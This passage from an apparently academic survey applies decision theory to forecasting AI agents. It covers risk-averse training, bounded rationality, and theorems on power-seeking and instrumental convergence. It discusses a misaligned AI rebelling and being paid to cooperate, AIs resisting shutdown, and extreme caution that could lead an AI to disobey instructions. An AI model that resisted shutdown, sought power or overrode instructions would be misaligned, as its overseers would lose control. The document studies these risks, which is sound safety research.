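Buchak answers that large sums mainly make the worst outcomes less likely, so the spread of results behind each one should be lopsided, and that a suitable lopsided spread restores the choices. She adds that people in thought experiments probably treat the prizes as certain goods. Under either reply, a forecaster still has the extra work of modeling the full spread behind each prize.

Another objection is that risk-weighting matters less when an agent evaluates many bets together. The agent with r(p) = p² values one bet with an even chance of −100 or +200 at −25. It values two independent bets like this at −12.5 in total, three at about +9, and a hundred at about 4,150. That is 41.5 per bet, close to the expected value of 50. An agent that sees its life as a long series of such bets should therefore act almost as if it were neutral about risk.

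This convergence requires many independent bets, none of which dominates the total, so it doesn't apply to a single very large gamble or to bets that all fail together. An agent that evaluates each bet separately will keep refusing them. To predict whether an agent will accept the next small bet, we need to know its u and r and how many bets it evaluates at once.

### Proposals to make AI agents risk-averse

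Developers may be able to choose an agent's attitude to risk instead of inferring it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could act as a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or as a tool whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Users' attitudes can differ even when their other judgments match. Two people may agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table, but only one may want an assistant that risks leaving them without dinner.

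Some training methods already use a form of rank-dependence. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a model to improve its worst results instead of its average result. Scoring a model by the average of its worst 10 per cent of results is equivalent to using a risk function that stays at 0 up to p = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The paper's own method lets an operator adjust how cautious the model is after training.

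Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose a kind of risk aversion that keeps all four axioms. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, over their wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here α sets the degree of risk aversion, and utility never exceeds 1 however large w becomes. The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning vast resources, and the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay as promised. If failure and non-payment both leave it with nothing, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it puts the chance of payment at 60 per cent, about $180 is enough.

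A small offer is enough to prevent rebellion because the AI's utility is limited. Risk-weighting alone would not make it enough. If utility were proportional to resources and r(p) = p², people would have to offer the AI about 96 per cent of what a successful rebellion would bring.

Thornley and MacAskill also prefer CARA because a CARA agent is immune to the usual money pumps and its choices don't depend on its existing wealth. Being offered many bets doesn't make it more willing to take risks, either. With α at 0.01, it refuses the bet that loses 100 or gains 200, no matter how many independent copies it is offered. They argue that an AI would therefore have little reason to abandon these preferences on reflection.

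The prediction that the AI will cooperate still depends on strong assumptions. The AI must consider payment more likely than successful rebellion, which an extremely powerful AI may not. Its risk aversion must also fall within a suitable range. If α is too high, the AI will prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. Even with α at 0.01, the AI would refuse a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extreme concern about catastrophes could make an AI disobey instructions, and they advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints.

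Whether training can produce these preferences is a separate question. Language models already show some aversion to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, trace it partly to alignment training, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that it rises with the stakes in four frontier models. But developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to them. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes. Its caution carried over imperfectly to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes.

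Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to act like a written character whose traits included CARA with α = 0.01. They then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. Across four such tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent correct choices, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original test format. For the two Gemma models, training on that format worked as well or better.

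The best version of the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble designed to check its exact degree of risk aversion. A forecaster could therefore expect more caution from such a model, but could not use the formula it was trained on to predict its choices between closely matched gambles. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which the written character was not meant to teach.

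## Limits on computation

An agent that weights outcomes by rank still has to work out each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities, then find the best option. No physical agent can always do that much calculation. To predict real agents, we need conditions that a system with limited time and memory can satisfy.

### What the classical axioms demand

Expected utility theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic. Under the laws of probability, an agent can't be less sure of a claim than of something that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim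 is false, the agent must give it probability 0. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit and settles on 10 per cent breaks these laws either way, although 10 per cent is a sensible estimate.

Even an agent that knows all the relevant facts may be unable to find the best option. A van that starts in one of 20 towns, visits the others and returns can take about 6 × 10¹⁶ different routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years to check them all. Faster methods can find the shortest route through 20 towns, but every known exact method can become too slow as the number of towns grows.

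*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The classical advice is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but this is probably infeasible. An agent that can't do better than guess the digit should take the 0.6.

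No agent can meet the classical standard when choosing between the following two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose. If that was a₀, then a₁ would be worth more, and if it was a₁, then a₀ would be worth more. The agent would therefore always choose the option it knew it would not choose, which is a contradiction. The same difficulty can arise when two agents try to predict each other.

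### Satisficing and bounded optimality

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that bounded agents satisfice. A satisficing agent sets a threshold, which Simon called an aspiration level. It then examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets the threshold.

Suppose an agent books the first hotel it finds with a rating of at least 7. If a website lists hotels rated 5, 8 and 9.5 in that order, the agent books the one rated 8, but it would book the one rated 9.5 if the website reversed the order. A forecaster has to know the threshold and the search order, but doesn't need to know how much better one acceptable hotel is than another. The forecaster can also predict how long the search will last. If each hotel independently has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, the agent will look at 20 hotels on average.

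If the search order never changes, satisficing can look like maximisation. Suppose the agent takes the best option whenever none reaches the threshold. Its choices then fit a ranking that puts acceptable options first, in search order, and the rest below them by rating. These choices satisfy contraction consistency, and an observer might conclude that the agent prefers the hotel rated 8 to the one rated 9.5. The observer would discover the mistake only when the search order changed.

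In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian credit Simon's work with helping to describe real agents, but find in it no general account of how a bounded agent should decide. Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to an agent's program instead of its individual choices. Given a machine M and an environment E, a program is boundedly optimal if it maximises

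V(l, M, E)

over all the programs l that can run on M, where V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. Such a program may choose badly in some situations, because avoiding those errors would take time that it can use better elsewhere.

To predict a boundedly optimal agent, we have to know both the machine and the environment. Suppose a trading agent has 5 seconds to respond to each offer. A quick program takes 1 second to find a trade worth 7, and a thorough program takes 10 seconds to find a trade worth 9. The quick program is better on this machine. The thorough program would be better if the machine were three times as fast, or if the deadline were 12 seconds, because it would then finish in time.

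Even with this knowledge, the forecaster still has to find the best program. There are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, so the forecaster's problem may be harder than the agent's. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly note that designing boundedly optimal agents is hard in general, because the theory moves the difficult decision from the agent to its designer. Bounded optimality is therefore most useful for forecasting simple agents or comparing a few known designs.

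### Choice with information costs

Another approach is to put a price on thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. In their model, an agent starts with a prior probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, which describes what it would do without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to p(x), at a cost proportional to the information involved. The agent maximises

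Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility of its choice, and the second term is the cost of information. The higher β is, the cheaper information is. The best choice probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the resources an agent needs to narrow down a set of possibilities. The amount depends only on the probability of what remains, increases as that probability falls, and is the same whether the agent narrows the set in one step or several. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities therefore takes the same resources as halving the set three times.

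Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0 and the agent is initially equally likely to choose either. At β = 1, it chooses the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent. At β = 5, the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 99 per cent. The last column of the table covers the case where habit or training gives the better option a prior probability of only 10 per cent.

| β | Chooses the better option, equal priors | Chooses the better option, 10% prior |
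|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

An agent with β = 1 violates even stochastic dominance, because when two options differ in utility by 1, it takes the one that is certain to be worse 27 per cent of the time. We can still predict how often it will choose each option. If the gap rises to 2 and nothing else changes, it should choose the better option about 88 per cent of the time.

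AI researchers use the version with equal priors, called Boltzmann rationality, to infer what people want from what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded, and that random noise doesn't capture these errors. The formula's predictions also depend on how we count the options. If we add an exact copy of the worse option and give all three equal priors, the chance of choosing the better one at β = 1 falls from 73 to 58 per cent.

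In models of rational inattention, the agent also decides what to learn before it chooses. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, asked when some cost of attention could explain an agent's mistakes. The observer knows the payoffs and how likely each state of the world is at the start, and records how often the agent takes each action in each state. Caplin and Dean proved that a cost function exists that explains the data if and only if two conditions hold:

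1. No improving action switches (NIAS): whenever the agent takes an action, no other available action would have a higher expected utility, given how likely each state is when the agent takes that action.
2. No improving attention cycles (NIAC): the agent couldn't raise its total expected utility, before attention costs, by reassigning what it learned among the decision problems.

An example with two equally likely states illustrates the second condition. In problem 1, the right action yields 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the wrong action yields nothing. In problem 2, the right action yields 10 in either state. Suppose the agent is right two-thirds of the time in problem 1 and three-quarters of the time in problem 2, whatever the state. Its average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If it had swapped its levels of accuracy, it would have averaged 11.25 and about 6.67,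 or about 17.92 in total. The swap would use the same two attention strategies, so the total attention cost would be no higher, and no such cost can explain why the agent attended more closely when less was at stake.

These choices satisfy NIAS, but the agent would violate it if it were right only 60 per cent of the time in problem 1. When it took the action suited to the first state, that state would be 60 per cent likely, so the action would be worth 6 on average. The other action would be worth 8 (40 per cent of 20), so the agent would be misusing what it had learned, regardless of how much effort the learning took.

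In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people learned more when rewards rose, and they shifted their attention to the distinctions that mattered most. These results rule out models in which people's learning doesn't respond to incentives, at least for simple tasks.

### Can a cost excuse any behaviour?

If a forecaster can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour, the triviality problem returns. In Ortega and Braun's formula, we can fit any observed frequencies by setting the priors equal to them and β to 0. We also can't tell from the agent's choices what it wants, because an agent with β = 1 and utilities U makes exactly the same choices as one with β = −1 and utilities −U, which tends to choose what it likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity.

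The objection is right about many ordinary records of choice, because they mix up what people want with what they notice (Caplin, 2016, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*). The objection fails when we know the payoffs and observe the same agent in several problems, as the example above shows. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) finds that NIAC is a special case of GARP, a standard test of whether choices fit some utility function. A theory that leaves attention costs unrestricted can therefore be as testable as one that leaves utilities unrestricted. However, NIAC doesn't restrict choices in a single decision problem, because there are no other problems among which to reassign attention.

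We can also use consistent choices to put bounds on the costs. Suppose the agent had instead been right three-quarters of the time in problem 1 and two-thirds of the time in problem 2. In problem 1, the extra accuracy was worth 1.25 to the agent, so it can't have cost more than that. In problem 2, the same extra accuracy would have been worth about 0.83, and the agent did without it, so it must have cost at least that much. If we offer a third problem in which the right action pays 20 in either state, the extra accuracy would be worth about 1.67. As long as the costs haven't changed, we can predict that the agent will be right more than two-thirds of the time.

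In *Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024), the cost of an option depends on how it divides the possible states into different payoffs, which we can observe. An investor faces three equally likely states and can choose a plan that pays 1 in the first, 3 in the second and 4 in the third, or a plan that always pays 2. The first plan averages about 2.67, so an investor who chooses the second must regard the first as costing at least 0.67 more to think through. If the investor then learns that the second state holds, the plans pay 3 and 2, and the model predicts a switch to the first. Plans that pay a different amount in every state are equally complex, so the model also predicts that the investor will choose the one with the higher average between any two of them.

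Operators can measure and limit how much computation an AI agent uses. A forecaster could use tasks with known payoffs to estimate β at each limit, and then predict choices in new tasks. Each limit needs its own estimate because longer reasoning can also make a model's answers less consistent. The prediction fails if, for example, an agent that chose the better option 73 per cent of the time with a payoff gap of 1 does so only 60 per cent of the time with a gap of 2.

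### Guarantees in the long run

Two other theories replace the axioms with requirements on how an agent learns. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. If the agent gives a mathematical claim a probability of 15 per cent, anyone can buy or sell shares in it at 15 cents each, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This condition is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, which an agent violates as soon as a bookmaker knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't.

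If an agent keeps pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, when about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells one share in each claim makes about 5 cents per share, and the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must eventually stop making this mistake. By a similar argument, if a fast program produces an endless series of true theorems, a logical inductor learns to assign them probabilities close to 1, often long before anyone could check their proofs.

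Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, but the condition guarantees very little about any particular day. For example, it allows the agent to correct the price of 7s only after a million digits, when the trader has made about $50,000, because the trader will make no more after that. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast a logical inductor improves are poor, and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and doesn't estimate how much computation a task will take.

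Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices and estimates its reward for each. It also considers many hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a predicted reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis's predictions keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions.

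One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Hypotheses bid for control of the decision by promising a reward. The winner pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that overpromise run out of money. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet on a new, very distant binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to accept the bet when the payment is below 1/2 and refuse it when the payment is above 1/2. It also learns to take the sure 1/2 in the paradoxical offer. More generally, if it can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a given reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run.

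That forecast does not assume transitivity or independence, but it concerns only the long-run average. An agent could earn nothing from its first million decisions and 0.5 from every later one. After two million decisions, its average would be 0.25, and after a hundred million it would be 0.495. To predict what the agent will do tomorrow, a forecaster has to know how fast it learns.

The theory predicts even less when such agents interact. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two of them playing the same game repeatedly can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents may learn either to cooperate or to defect in this game.

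### Competence instead of axioms

In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the starting point is how well an agent performs, with no assumption that its preferences are rational. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state or completing a series of up to n steps, or a choice between several such series. It meets the regret bound if, for every goal of this kind,

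P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

If the best possible agent would succeed 90 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 81 per cent of the time. We can use this bound directly to forecast success, but not to predict which route the agent will take.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. An observer can recover an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

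|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The agent must therefore have learned a model of its environment, at least in the sense that its choices contain the information.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot's push opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We give the robot a task it can complete in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than k times. The chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. An optimal robot therefore presses blue when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. We can estimate from the switch at 7 that a push works about seven times in ten.

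If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for agents that can handle goals with 101 steps, and about 0.024 for 1,001 steps. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

Richens and colleagues show that a competent agent's choices reflect how the environment really works, whereas the beliefs that Savage's theorem attributes to an agent may be false. In a variant of their theorem, the agent only needs to do nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the environment, and an observer can recover that model even if it is inaccurate.

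The proof covers only finite environments with fixed rules, in which the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other. It doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent can act optimally without revealing anything about these probabilities. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that always fails at even one kind of goal violates the regret bound. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents did fail completely at some goals, but the model recovered from their choices was still fairly accurate when their average performance was good.

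*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could toss a coin between the two buttons every time and reveal nothing. The paper also extended the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, but only for goals that refer to the true state. An agent could achieve such a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may perform perfectly while knowing little about the true state.

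An agent that moves between environments also needs a suitable memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For example, a delivery robot might work in two buildings with identical lobbies, where the mailroom is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must usually differ between the buildings by the time it reaches the lobby. If its expected loss in each building is at most 10 per cent of the loss from a wrong turn, after adjusting for delay and for the chance of reaching the lobby, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A forecaster can't predict which way the robot will turn from the lobby alone, but often can by also reading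 its memory.

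## Predicting power-seeking when the goals are unknown

A forecaster who can test an agent's choices or read its memory has evidence about that particular agent. Forecasts based on instrumental convergence, such as the prediction that capable AI will resist shutdown, must hold without such evidence.

Omohundro applied the idea to AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it's destroyed. Later writers treat most of these as forms of power.

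In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define a state's power, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They also count how many ways of reassigning the rewards among the states favour each action. Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can settle in any of three states, one of which is shutdown. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so in this sense most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

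The theorem covers only agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

### Random goals and available lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that goals are rewards for states. In his framework, an agent moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes, so the agent has a set of available lotteries at each position in the tree. The agent has more power at a position where this set is larger.

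To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, with utilities between 0 and 1. The probability distribution must meet three conditions:

1. It is symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment of utilities is.
2. It is regular: it gives some probability to every region of possible assignments that has non-zero volume.
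3. It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

The distribution can otherwise take any form. The agent then maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

A type of power is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose a position that offers more of it as one that offers less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney compares four types of power.

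| Type of power | What the stronger position offers | Result for random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | Every lottery in the weaker position, and others | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | Lotteries that surround those in the weaker position on every side | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | Inclusion, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Only weakly convergent |
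| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | Interiority, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strictly convergent |

For example, suppose a factory will make cups, bowls or plates, and an agent can work there as a clerk or as a manager. We don't know which product the agent wants the factory to make.

As an example of inclusion, suppose the factory will make cups if the agent is a clerk, while a manager can choose between cups and bowls. An agent that prefers bowls to cups will become a manager. An agent that prefers cups can get them in either job, so it tosses a coin. If ties between products have probability zero, a random agent becomes a manager 75 per cent of the time.

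To illustrate interiority, suppose each of the three products has a one-in-three chance if the agent is a clerk. If it is a manager, each product has at least a 30 per cent chance, and the agent can give the remaining 10 percentage points to any one of them. A manager can therefore raise the chance of its favourite to 40 per cent, whichever product that is, so every agent that isn't indifferent among all three becomes a manager.

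Permuted inclusion gives a weaker forecast. In an example from Tarsney, the weaker position gives cups a 1/2 chance, bowls 1/3 and plates 1/6. The stronger position offers a choice between two lotteries, one with cups at 1/3 and bowls at 1/2, and another with cups at 1/6 and bowls at 2/3. Both leave plates at 1/6. Swapping the labels of cups and bowls turns the weaker position's lottery into the first of these. But every agent that prefers cups to bowls will choose the weaker position, and every agent that prefers bowls will choose the stronger one, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

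Permuted interiority restores a strict tendency. Suppose the chances of cups, bowls and plates are 50, 30 and 20 per cent if the agent becomes a clerk. A manager starts with 18, 28 and 48 per cent and can add the remaining 6 points to any product. An agent that wants only cups will become a clerk, since a manager can raise their chance only to 24 per cent. An agent that wants only plates will become a manager. These two goals are equally likely. But an agent that likes cups and plates equally and dislikes bowls will also become a manager, because that can raise their combined chance from 70 to 72 per cent. Agents with goals close to this one will do the same, which makes management the more likely choice overall.

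Several items on Bostrom's list are special cases of inclusion or interiority. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information doesn't remove any plan either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Good's theorem relies on the same idea. Money or computing power may expand an agent's options in every direction, but Tarsney accepts that this is a considerable idealisation.

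The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without any drawbacks, it is useful, but so is anything else without drawbacks, even a birthday candle. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents will take risks for power. The more serious limitation is that real choices usually involve trade-offs. A manager may gain influence over some outcomes and lose it over others, so neither the old position nor the new one includes or surrounds the other.

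### Why no measure of power ranks every position

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of positions is even weakly convergent for every distribution that meets his conditions, which rules out ranking all positions by some overall measure of power.

His proof compares a veto with a boost when there are three products. An agent with a veto can exclude one product and leave the other two equally likely, while an agent with a boost can raise one product's chance to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

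| Agent | Utilities of the three products | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid one bad product, so it chooses the veto, while the hard-to-please agent wants only one product, so it chooses the boost. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and still make almost every agent easily pleased, or almost every agent hard to please. Therefore, no ranking that puts one option above the other holds for every distribution that meets these conditions.

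One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability an agent could give to an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "cups or bowls". With three products there are eight events, including the impossible and certain ones, and the averages are about 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost. The measure therefore ranks the veto higher, but a forecaster who relied on it would be wrong about nearly every hard-to-please agent.

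We can predict more if we know more about the goals. If we scale an agent's utilities so that its best product has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, the agent chooses the veto when the middle product's utility is more than 1/3. If we knew that each product's utility was drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, we could predict that a random agent would choose the veto two-thirds of the time.

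### How little rationality Proposition 2 needs

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he doubts Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation will make them do so. His proof of Proposition 2 supports a more general result that he doesn't state. The proof takes the best lottery in the weaker position and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is available in the stronger position, because the lotteries there surround the original on every side. The same shift is possible for any lottery in the weaker position, so the conclusion follows from three conditions:

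1. The agent strictly prefers at least one outcome to another.
2. The agent respects stochastic dominance, in the sense that it strictly prefers a lottery to which someone has made such a shift.
3. The agent doesn't adopt a plan that it ranks below another available plan, and it doesn't abandon the plan it adopts.

If the agent chose the weaker position, it would adopt a plan that it ranks below one in the stronger position, which the last condition forbids. The argument doesn't use completeness, independence or continuity. It doesn't need full transitivity, but there must be at least one plan that the agent doesn't rank below any other, or the agent couldn't meet the planning condition. The argument applies to each agent individually, so we don't have to assume anything about how likely different goals are.

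An agent might prefer cups to plates and have preference gaps between bowls and each of the other two. As a manager, it could use a random draw to give the 10 spare points to cups with probability 2/3 and to bowls with probability 1/3. The overall chances would then be about 36.7 per cent for cups, 33.3 per cent for bowls and 30 per cent for plates. Compared with being a clerk, this moves about 3.3 points from plates to cups and leaves bowls unchanged. The agent therefore won't become a clerk, despite its preference gaps.

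This example shows that the agent must be able to randomise. If it had to give all 10 points to one product, each choice would change the chance of bowls, and the agent might have a preference gap between every plan open to a manager and staying a clerk. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need to randomise, because any random mixture of plans includes at least one that is as good as the mixture.

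The argument applies to an agent that follows the Caprice Rule and can randomise, and to a resolute agent that weights outcomes by rank, provided that the resolute agent's risk function always rises with probability. It doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the average of its worst 10 per cent of results. Such an agent is indifferent between the two jobs, because both leave at least a 30 per cent chance of the product it likes least. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that chooses with Boltzmann noise. With β = 1 and utilities of 1, 0 and 0, that agent would become a manager only about 52 per cent of the time, even if it knew it would use the position perfectly.

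Tarsney points out that an expected utility maximiser will also accept a small risk to gain this type of power. Any agent that meets the three conditions and can randomise will do the same. Suppose trying to become a manager carries a risk that the factory will simply make plates. If the risk is below 1/21 (about 4.8 per cent), the lotteries available from trying still surround the clerk's lottery, so the agent will try. Above that level, the forecast depends on the agent's goals. An expected utility maximiser that values only cups will accept a risk of up to 1/6, while one that values cups and bowls equally and plates at 0 will accept no more than 1/21.

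It also matters how the outcomes are described. If the agent cares about how it gets its cups, then cups made under its management and cups made while it is a clerk are different outcomes, and neither job offers every lottery that the other does. An agent that dislikes managing enough will become a clerk. Tarsney concedes that no type of power is absolutely convergent once we allow such preferences. He suggests that weak and strict convergence may still hold, because a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it.

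Propositions 1, 3 and 4 need assumptions beyond the three conditions. The forecast in Proposition 1 depends partly on how agents break ties, since an agent that always kept its current job when indifferent might stay a clerk. Propositions 3 and 4 also assume that an agent is as likely to have one set of goals as the same goals with the outcomes swapped. This assumption is about where goals come from, so it can't follow from any axiom of rationality.

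### When an agent prefers fewer options

The planning condition is easy to overlook because Tarsney makes the standard assumption that the agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. A sophisticated agent that distrusts its later choices may turn down power.

Suppose an agent assigns cups a utility of 1, bowls 0.5 and plates 0, but knows that working as a manager will make it want plates. As a clerk it expects 0.5. If it becomes a manager and acts on its new preferences, it will give the spare points to plates, which is worth only 0.45 by its present standards. A sophisticated agent therefore becomes a clerk. A resolute agent becomes a manager, gives the points to cups as planned and expects 0.55. A naive agent also becomes a manager, but then gives the points to plates and gets 0.45. The naive agent meets the first half of the planning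 condition, which is enough to predict that it will take the manager's job but not what it will do there.

Agents with fixed goals can also have reason for such distrust. The sophisticated risk-weighted agent that refused a free test had fixed goals, but it knew that it would act on a positive result in a way it currently considered too risky. Gallow gives an example in which even an expected utility maximiser with fixed goals pays to avoid free information.

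In this example, the agent wants only paperclips and will later decide whether to hand one over. A predictor that is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if it will hand one over, and none otherwise. Before deciding, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from revealing its prediction. The agent follows evidential decision theory, which means it chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

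If the agent knows the prediction, it will refuse to pay, because keeping the paperclip leaves it one better off whatever the prediction was. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, it will pay, because paying means that the 100 paperclips are already there. A sophisticated agent pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, then pays one more, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent learns the prediction, still pays the one paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99.

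An agent that can bind itself to a plan acts like a resolute agent, so Proposition 2 also applies to it. If it can't bind itself, we have to know whether it trusts its later choices before we can predict that it will seek power.

### Biases in an agent with random desires

Gallow asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we know almost nothing about its desires. Each outcome in the model is a complete way the world could turn out, including which action Sia took. Gallow assumes that our expectation of how much Sia values an outcome is the same for every outcome, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and that learning how much Sia values one outcome gives us no information about the others.

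Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions in a single decision, whatever they lead to. But with three or more actions, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to make some choices than others.

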